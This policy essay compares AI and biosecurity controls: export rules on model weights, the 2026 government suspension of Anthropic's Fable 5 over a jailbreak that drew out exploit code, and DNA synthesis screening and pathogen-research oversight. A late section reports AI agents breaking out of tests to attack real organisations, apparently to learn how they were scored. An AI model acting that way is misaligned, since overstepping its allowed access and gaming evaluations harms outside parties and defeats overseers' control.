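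The authorities also acted late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers had already read the manuscripts by the time the advisory board intervened. This delay supports Esvelt's proposal to restrict a few kinds of experiment before there is anything to publish.

### The control on model weights

The first American export control on AI model weights was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule placed weights under their own export control classification number (ECCN), 4E091. This entry covered the "parameters" of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100 chips would take about 29 days to perform that many operations.

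A company needed a licence to send such weights anywhere abroad, and officials would presume that applications should be denied, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. The rule made exceptions for companies from the United States and close partners, and set security conditions for storing weights in riskier countries. The bureau also claimed authority over some weights that foreign companies trained abroad on controlled chips.

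Open-weight models were exempt, however much computing their training had taken, and so were closed models less powerful than the best open one. This was sensible in one way, since a buyer who was refused a closed model could download an equally good open one. But it left the decision to publish entirely to the developer. A company might need a licence to send its weights to one data centre in India, but it would not need one to publish them for anyone to download.

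The bureau never enforced the control. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes, but the Commerce Department abandoned the whole rule in a press release on 13 May. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation. Most protests had been about the worldwide chip limits, so the weight control seems to have been dropped mainly because it was in the same document.

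A press release can't repeal a regulation, so ECCN 4E091 stayed in the rule book for another 18 months, and companies had to judge for themselves how risky it was to ignore it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General whether the press release counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The bureau deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted rented computing power. The bureau also deleted the provision on weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight.

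### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The government did use export law against AI models while that entry was in the regulations, but under other powers. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to access either.

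| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The White House sets up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its letter, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 23 June | A legal technology company sues the government over the order |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
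| 30 June | The department withdraws the licence requirement |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

The order was formally an export control. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls it an "export control directive". Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required an individual export licence and remained in force until another letter changed it. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it cut off Americans as well.

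The department used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two powers the letter cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, so it is a strange basis for an order against every foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff.

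The two sides disagreed about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the result enabled a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, as Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*.

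Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested could produce the same exploit code. If this is right, the order kept almost no capability from attackers. The evidence comes from the company with the most to lose, but the government has not published a rebuttal. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The technical argument resembles the one over intrusion software, because defenders and attackers both start by finding flaws in code.

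The licence requirement ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards and made commitments about its future conduct. The company trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* quotes the letter in which Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releases of these and future models, and report malicious activity.

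The order's legality is still unclear. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling.

| What the government controls | Fit with export law | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign staff and data centres, but not ordinary users, who never receive the weights |
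| Particular answers | Arguable, if an answer contains information needed to make or use a controlled item | Users who ask about those subjects |
| Any use of the running model | Doubtful, because the user receives no copy of the model | Every foreign user |

The letter seems intended to cover all use. But, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out, the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it. The government could answer that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. The essay counters that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, yet the export rules don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

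The administration had tools besides export law. It had chosen voluntary review ten days earlier. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, without requiring a licence. Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers". Export law was attractive because it was fast and binding and required very little explanation.

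### Tiered access to data on pathogens

Biologists face a similar choice about the data that train AI models. Biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences, and developers can leave some sequences out. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2 without sequences from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, then published the weights in 2025. As intended, the model did badly on those viruses. James Black and colleagues then trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people and restored some of the missing ability.

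Leaving data out of a published model's training helps only if the data are hard to get elsewhere. Jassi Pannu, Doni Bloomfield and other biosecurity researchers have proposed sorting new biological data into levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Nearly all data would remain open. Data that could teach a model how a dangerous virus spreads more easily or escapes immunity would go only to users with a verified identity and a legitimate purpose. The most hazardous data would stay on secure computers, where approved researchers could train and test models without taking a copy away.

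Biologists already accept milder controls on access to data. GISAID, the main database for influenza and coronavirus sequences, makes users register and agree to conditions, and many collections of human genomes restrict access to protect patients' privacy.

Tiered access can't withdraw genomes that are already public, including those of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus. It is more likely to work for measurements of what particular mutations do. A model needs these measurements to learn which mutations matter. Producing them takes skilled staff and a suitable laboratory, so a few funders and institutions could apply the access rules before the data are released. Vaccine researchers might then wait months for approval, particularly those in poorer countries or at little-known institutions.

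A tiered system would also have given American officials the workable option between full publication and secrecy that they could not find in 2012. But it needs a change in export law. Data restricted to approved users are not in the public domain, so a database's operator may need a licence for each transfer to a vetted laboratory abroad.

### Irreversibility against speech, science and competition

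An example with invented numbers makes the argument from irreversibility easier to judge. Suppose that publishing a model's weights brings one unit of benefit a month, and that an undetected danger in the model would do 200 units of harm. Delaying publication by three months for testing loses three units of benefit. The delay is worthwhile if the tests have more than a 1.5 per cent chance of finding the danger and preventing the harm. If a similar model is already free to download, publishing this one might add only 10 units of harm, and the chance would have to exceed 30 per cent.

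This supports a short delay before releasing a model that would be the first of its kind in public. It gives little support to a permanent ban, because open-weight models lag by only a few months, and none to a delay without testing. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly accepts that developers lose control once they publish, but argues that export controls can still help at the right choke points.

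Free speech is a serious objection to controls on papers but a weaker one to controls on weights. People read papers, and programmers read source code, but nobody reads weights to learn what the author thinks. No court has settled the matter, however. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. The judges in the Bernstein case objected that officials had no firm deadline or clear standards, and that their decisions were not promptly reviewed by a court. The Fable letter had the same defects. Adding the missing protections would slow the government somewhat, but it would make officials state what danger they had found.

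Scientists object that restrictions also stop people who could find remedies. This was the complaint against the intrusion software entry, and it also applies to the Fable order, which the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. The objection is weaker for the H5N1 methods, which only a limited number of laboratories could use for surveillance or vaccines. Those laboratories could have received the papers privately if the law had allowed it.

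Competition is the hardest objection to answer. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American export controls cannot stop advanced AI from spreading, though the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition. An American rule on publishing weights would not bind the Chinese companies that make several of the best open-weight models. It would prevent harm only where an American company was about to publish something that nobody else had, and American companies already keep most of their best models closed. For those models, the greater danger is theft, which a licence requirement would not prevent.

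## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A gene sequence can spread as freely as model weights, but it does nothing until someone turns it into DNA, and most laboratories pay a company to do that. Synthesis screening, biology's nearest equivalent to the choke point in AI chips, means checking these orders and the customers who place them before shipping.

Screening DNA orders only partly resembles controlling chip exports. More than 700 companies sell synthetic DNA, while only a few can make an advanced chip. An AI developer needs thousands of chips, so a control that blocks most sales slows it down, whereas someone planning an attack may need only one order to get through. Firms with roughly 80 per cent of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. A control covering that share of chip supply would be severe, but an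 attacker could avoid DNA screening by ordering from the firms that make up the other 20 per cent.

### From order to shipment

A supplier can screen a DNA order with software that moves a window along the sequence and compares each stretch with databases of genes from dangerous organisms. For a gene 1,000 bases long, a 200-base window, the length in the first binding American rules, gives 801 overlapping stretches to compare, while a 50-base window gives 951. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 bases, so an exact match is hardly ever a coincidence. Many false alarms come from harmless organisms that share genes with dangerous relatives.

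If screening finds no match, the company normally makes the DNA and ships it. If it finds one, the staff check the customer. According to a compliance guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, they should confirm that the customer belongs to a legitimate institution and has a legitimate need for the DNA. They should also confirm the institution's legal standing and its reason for using synthetic DNA. Someone with biological training then judges whether the sequence is dangerous and whether it fits the stated work. The company then ships the order or refuses it, and may report it to the authorities.

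A vaccine laboratory that orders a gene from a dangerous virus will probably get it after a delay, but an amateur biologist with no institution may struggle to get the same gene, no matter how good her reasons are.

### From resemblance to function

Screening began with lists of organisms. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage of the 2024 American rules used two existing lists: the government's list of regulated pathogens and toxins, and the Commerce Control List for exports.

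An organism's name is only a rough guide to what its genes do. Most genes in a dangerous bacterium handle ordinary upkeep, such as copying its DNA, and its harmless relatives have similar ones. An unlisted species may also carry a gene that contributes to disease. The US health department's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Federal Register, 2023) therefore recommends that screening should eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The Australia Group's list of genetic elements similarly distinguishes genes from bacteria and fungi by what they do.

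AI is another reason for the change. Jason Gammack, who runs a company that makes DNA, warns in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that AI may redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles a known threat.

Judging what a DNA sequence does is much harder than matching it to a known one. Databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, but working out its function can take years of experiments, and its effect may depend on the genes around it. Better knowledge of function can also reduce false alarms. Under the 2024 rules, suppliers could exempt sequences that matched a listed organism but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

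Audits and computer tests have found that current screening misses some orders it should stop, and that performance varies by supplier and tool. Screening software therefore needs regular updates. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that someone has to pay for these updates and check that suppliers install them.

### How many harmless orders does screening stop?

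Nobody knows how many customers intend harm, but the share is surely tiny, and this limits how well any screening can work. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that suppliers receive a million orders a year and that ten are dangerous. The software flags 95 per cent of the dangerous orders and, by mistake, 1 per cent of the harmless ones. The number of harmless orders flagged for each dangerous one is then:

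(999,990 × 0.01) ÷ (10 × 0.95) ≈ 1,053

The table shows the result for other error rates, which are also illustrative.

| Harmless orders flagged by mistake | Dangerous orders caught | Harmless orders flagged in a year | Harmless orders flagged per dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 50,000 | 5,050 |
| 1% | 95% | 10,000 | 1,053 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1,000 | 105 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 1,000 | 125 |

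Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent cuts the burden tenfold. Even then, a flagged order has less than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, so a company can't simply refuse every order the software flags.

Human reviewers do most of the sorting. Suppose that in the 1 per cent case they correctly clear 99 per cent of the harmless orders and wrongly clear 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. They would refuse about 100 harmless orders and eight or nine dangerous ones, a ratio of roughly 12 to 1. The 10 per cent figure may be optimistic, because a reviewer who sees a thousand harmless orders for each dangerous one can easily get into the habit of approving orders.

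Better software won't remove every false alarm. When a vaccine researcher orders a gene from a dangerous virus, the software correctly identifies the gene, and only the customer check can show that the order is harmless.

At half an hour each, 10,000 reviews would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time employees for the whole industry. The total cost is low, but a small supplier would still need someone qualified to do the work. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall told KPBS in 2019 that the cost of making genes keeps falling while screening costs stay fairly fixed, because highly paid staff must spend time on near-matches. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that each £1 spent on screening in the UK would avert £3.50 in losses, ChinaTalk reports. Any such estimate depends heavily on a guess about how likely a deliberate pandemic is.

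### From an honour system to a condition of funding

*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening from 2002, when researchers reported that they had made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and DNA companies used it voluntarily. Leading suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to checking sequences and customers. The government issued its first guidance, which was also voluntary, in 2010.

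*Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, made a reasonable case for leaving screening voluntary, arguing that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves on. Gammack now calls the result "largely an honor system", in which a company that skips screening may win the order. Suppliers also have a reason to leave the expense to others, because screening protects everyone, including the customers of companies that don't pay for it.

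In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that would require researchers, as a condition of federal life-science funding, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. Its two stages were planned for 26 April 2025 and 13 October 2026. In the second, suppliers would check sequences as short as 50 bases, look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity whatever organism they came from, and assess short orders together.

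The change of president complicated this timetable. President Trump revoked the AI order on which the framework rested. On 5 May 2025 he signed another order, which gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework and called for an extension to research without federal funding. The office missed the deadline by 15 months. The standard therefore changed on 13 October 2026 under a framework that the government had already decided to replace. Shortly before the change, Ram (2026) noted in the legal news service Law360 that promised guidance on applying the function-based standard had not appeared.

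### Whom the new policy binds

The White House issued its replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy applies to people and organisations that receive federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient. They must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.

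Suppliers have to meet the policy's requirements only if they want to sell to these customers. They must check orders of 50 bases or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are, report orders the software flags, and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

It leaves out:

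- privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals
- suppliers that sell only to them
- orders shorter than 50 bases
- DNA synthesisers already in use
- foreign buyers without American federal funding.

*A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. That figure may understate the gap in screening requirements, because someone buying DNA for an attack may not be part of any recognised research. A supplier that sells to customers with and without federal funding might find it simpler to screen everyone, but NTI says nothing requires this.

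For those it binds, the policy is much stricter than its predecessor. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against her whole institution. NIST will also test suppliers and software, whereas suppliers previously vouched for themselves. NIST has a basis for this work, since EBRC (2025), a consortium for engineering biology, reported that industry generally supported the pass and fail measures for NIST's test data.

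According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, Stanford biologist Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Esvelt also welcomed the policy, though he found some of its terms vague and thought the 50-base minimum left a gap.

A future administration could revise the policy, as this one did with the framework of 2024.

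### The open letter and the two bills

Only Congress can easily extend the duty to the whole American market. On 3 June 2026, researchers, technologists and former officials published an open letter asking for this (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). Suleyman signed as head of Microsoft AI, alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

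Three weeks later, US Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted the letter to the White House science office. It warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would "meaningfully erode". This is a forecast, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear effect from mid-2025 models. But screening would be worthwhile even if AI didn't help people make biological weapons, since trained biologists can already misuse synthetic DNA.

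AI companies give up little by supporting the measure, because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost. The DNA companies' support is more telling, although they also have an interest, since a law would stop competitors from undercutting them by skipping the checks. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warn that screening rules could entrench large suppliers, which can afford compliance more easily. They favour public NIST standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

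Two bills would cover at least part of what the letter asked for. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. It would have the Commerce Department require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, and set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, as National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) reports. Representatives August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan sponsored a narrower House bill. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as introduced on 31 August and still in committee.

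Both bills lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and aim for a law early in the next Congress. The law it proposes would cover resellers and makers of synthesisers, apply to sales to foreign and American customers, and have the Commerce Department review the rules every two years.

### Machines on the laboratory bench

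A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a supplier. If these machines became cheap and could reliably make whole genes, screening orders would be much less effective as a control. Authorities would have to watch thousands of laboratories instead of hundreds of companies, or rely on the machines' manufacturers.

American policy takes the second course. Under the 2024 framework, manufacturers were to check buyers and track machines that changed hands (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2024). The November policy also requires new machines to refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. This brings the supplier's check into the laboratory, where it is probably less dependable because the owner has permanent physical control of the machine, whereas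 a supplier's customers have no physical access to its equipment.

Gronvall pointed out in the *Science* report that the policy doesn't cover the many machines already in laboratories. According to 王, it encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy these machines back. Gronvall also noted that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch, and she wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

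DNA synthesisers don't yet replace suppliers. According to ChinaTalk, cost, sequence length and suppliers' economies of scale still limit the machines. The Australia Group's lower threshold for synthesisers suggests that governments take shorter sequences more seriously than they used to.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) support screening but report that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers. They accept that screening may become less robust than they once hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority. Sentinel Bio is already starting a programme on other points in the supply chain, including contract research companies and automated laboratories.

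### Screening compared with an export licence

Unlike export licensing, screening can cover every order, including the domestic sales that licensing officers never see.

The other major difference is that officials grant export licences, while a company decides whether to fill an order for DNA. The company knows the product and can act much faster than a licensing office, often deciding within days. But it loses revenue whenever it refuses an order, and a mistaken approval may never be discovered.

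Australia Group members warn each other when they refuse an export licence, but DNA suppliers have no equally established way to share news of a refused order. The November policy partly makes up for this in the United States by requiring screening services to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. If those authorities have enough staff to read the reports, they can see patterns that no single supplier would notice. Based on the figures in the earlier example, they might receive about a thousand reports of harmless orders for each useful report.

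Screening and export controls can reinforce each other. A company in the United States may need an export licence for a listed gene even after the order has passed screening, and the customer check gives the company some of the information it needs to apply. But the company has to follow two sets of definitions, and the difference between them will grow as screening moves from checking sequences against lists to assessing their function.

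### Could screening spread without a treaty?

Outside the United States, no major supplier country has yet put a general screening duty into force.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Voluntary, though it covers customers, sequences and benchtop machines |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act, December 2025 | Would bind all suppliers in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global annual revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
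| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Would make screening compulsory, but has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national screening mandate | BGI, GenScript and Tsingke belong to the industry consortium |

Coverage elsewhere is poor. Only 69 of the more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*. This is consistent with screening covering 80 per cent of capacity, because the largest companies are the most likely to screen and some smaller ones may screen without saying so. Researchers interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by the suppliers they used. Zakaria and colleagues attribute such gaps mostly to a lack of rules and to cost, and rarely to opposition. Free software and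 a common standard can help with both main causes. An international screening standard, ISO 20688-2, has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it.

Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could achieve much of what a treaty would. American buyers make roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign companies would have to meet those rules to sell to them. Companies with a screening system in place might then use it for other customers too. On this reasoning, American rules could reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide.

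The estimate assumes rules for the entire American market, but the November policy covers only federally funded buyers. Many purchases come from pharmaceutical companies and others that may use private money. Market access would be a much stronger incentive if Congress passed a general law, and stronger still if the EU adopted its act, because few large suppliers could ignore both markets.

China is the most important test of screening because it has about 34 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA suppliers. ChinaTalk argues that screening suits cooperation with Beijing because neither side has to trust the other. A country that screens DNA orders is safer even if its rival doesn't, whereas a country that limits its weapons may be worse off if its rival secretly breaks the agreement. China also has its own reasons to act, since it doesn't want a pandemic to start there and its developers release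 many open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

Market pressure matters most for small suppliers that sell locally, but it is weakest there because they have no American or European customers to lose. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. That would mean at least 560 of some 700 companies, about eight times the number with identifiable screening today. Access to the American market could lead many exporters to screen, but other suppliers would need cheap tools and, in most cases, a law in their own country requiring it.

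## Oversight of AI developers and biological laboratories

A laboratory can pass every check on its DNA orders and still run a dangerous experiment or let a virus escape. Containment plans therefore also include inspections of laboratories and AI developers, as in Suleyman's step on audits. Since the 1990s, the United States has regulated who may hold dangerous pathogens, and since 2012 it has reviewed risky experiments. Comparable rules for AI developers are only now taking effect.

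### Registering dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Owning them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress introduced controls on shipments of listed pathogens in 1996 and extended them to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

Under the resulting Federal Select Agent Program, anyone who wants to hold one of several dozen listed pathogens or toxins must register first. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and government inspectors visit the facilities. Unregistered possession can bring up to five years in prison. These rules apply to both universities and companies, whoever funds the work. A few kinds of experiment with listed agents also need the government's prior approval.

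Of all the existing rules, these come closest to the AI licences proposed in containment plans. But like the export lists, they can omit a newly discovered virus. Registration also doesn't prevent mistakes. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground had supposedly killed. Dugway, a registered facility, had been sending out live spores for more than a decade.

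Biosafety levels govern how staff handle a pathogen once they have it. At level 2, staff limit access to the laboratory and use a ventilated cabinet for work that could cause splashes. At level 3, for microbes that can cause serious disease through the air, the building must also draw air inwards. The laboratory assesses the risk and proposes a level, and a committee at its institution usually has to agree. The federal manual that defines the levels is advisory unless something else makes it binding, such as the terms of a grant or the registration of a listed pathogen. A privately funded company that works on an unlisted virus can largely choose its own precautions, within ordinary workplace safety law.

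### From a list of pathogens to a list of outcomes

American policy on dual-use research of concern addresses whether an experiment is worth doing, which registration and biosafety levels do not determine. The term covers life-science research whose results someone could readily misapply to cause serious harm. The policy has changed repeatedly since the dispute over the H5N1 papers.

| Year | Research covered | What was new |
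|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment with 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Federal agencies had to review what they funded |
| 2014 | The same | Researchers and their institutions had to review it first |
| 2017 | Work likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous | Review above the funding agency, before any money |
| 2024 | Both of these categories, with wider coverage | One policy for both, due to start on 6 May 2025 |
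| 2026 | Any biological agent, judged by the likely outcome | A ban on federal funding for the most dangerous work |

Under the 2017 rules, a project went to outside review only if the agency that wanted to fund it referred it, and agencies referred very few. In 2023 the health department's inspector general reported that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had not referred a grant that paid for work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. NIH had decided that the work didn't meet the rules' definition.

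The 2024 policy never took effect, though universities had already prepared for its requirements. The day before it was due to start, the presidential order that sent the DNA screening framework back for revision also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed its September deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

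The order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices from May and June 2025 that implemented the suspension. For over a year, then, the United States had no permanent process for deciding which suspended projects could resume.

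The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for life-science research in listed countries of concern. The suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new reviews.

### One experiment under review

Suppose a virologist at an American university wants federal money to find out whether a bird virus could adapt to mammals. Such an adaptation would change which species the virus infects, which is one of the seven outcomes the policy lists. Others include making a pathogen spread more easily, resist treatment or evade immunity.

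Before applying for funding, a researcher must classify her own project, attesting in writing whether it is dangerous gain-of-function research, potentially so, or neither. The policy bans funding for work with "a substantial risk" of a listed outcome, if the result could seriously harm society. It allows funding, after review, for work that could "potentially" lead to such an outcome, which it explains as a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy does not quantify either term, although the difference between them determines whether a project is reviewed or refused.

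If the researcher answers "potentially", she and a committee at her university write a first analysis of the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. Another university official certifies that the application is accurate. If the funding agency is interested, she and the committee write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment to avoid the dangerous outcome. A single national board then reviews the project, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation, but the agency makes the final decision.

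Under this policy the agency can refuse only its money. If a foundation paid for the same experiment, the university would have to report it to its main federal funder once a year. The policy "strongly encourages" universities to stop dangerous work that others fund, but it doesn't forbid them to continue. (If the virus is a select agent, the separate rules on registration still apply.)

Once she has federal funding, the committee checks the project at least annually. If the research turns out to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, she has to stop immediately and tell the university and the agency within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report this, she could lose the grant and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

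### Honest mistakes and private money

A researcher who answers "neither" avoids most of this unless the agency disagrees. The national board may audit up to 25 per cent of these answers each year. If agencies consider 10,000 proposals a year and nearly all researchers answer "neither", auditing a quarter of them would mean about 2,500 audits, or ten every working day, so the board will probably do far fewer.

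Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) warns that institutions that give false answers may also be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses and rewards whistleblowers. This should discourage lying, but it does much less about virologists who sincerely underestimate the risks of their own experiments, which seems the more likely problem.

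With the move from lists to outcomes, the rules now cover dangerous experiments with unlisted viruses. But honest mistakes are also easier to make, because a name on a list is easier to check than a prediction. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. The policy's text gives this concern some support, because it permits potentially dangerous research after review but defines the required safety plan as "not a plan on how to allow" such research.

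The larger gap is privately funded research. A footnote in the policy states that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require further legislation, and the policy leaves the options to a working group. Institutions without federal money need only consider following the rules voluntarily, though ignoring them may count against a later application for federal funding. The DNA screening policy has the same gap.

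Some private laboratories may be unknown to the authorities. In December 2022 a code-enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running out of a building that should have been empty. The building held an unlicensed laboratory with nearly a thousand mice and containers labelled with the names of infectious agents. Rules attached to grants could not have applied to it.

Purely computational work is also exempt, unless it involves a listed foreign entity. A researcher can use AI to design a new virus without this review, which starts only when she proposes to make the virus.

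### When AI agents left their tests

AI developers have mostly been their own inspectors, and the incidents of 2026 are the best evidence so far of how well that works.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during the cybersecurity test described earlier, although nobody had told them to attack a real company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

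On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had misconfigured. The earliest cases dated from April, and one model's software had run on 15 outside systems. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has also cited losses of control at Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent model evaluators (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Relying on outside evaluators does not remove this risk, because they also have to run the agents.

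Once the companies knew about the incidents, they published reports, let outsiders investigate and paused some work. Their main weakness was in detecting the incidents. Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI had traced the attackers, and Anthropic disclosed some of its cases months after they happened. Dugway's mistake came to light similarly, when a recipient tested the sample. Safeguards that rely on developers to report failures can't cover those the developers haven't noticed.

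### The European Union's new powers

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models on the European market and sets extra duties for those that pose a systemic risk. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

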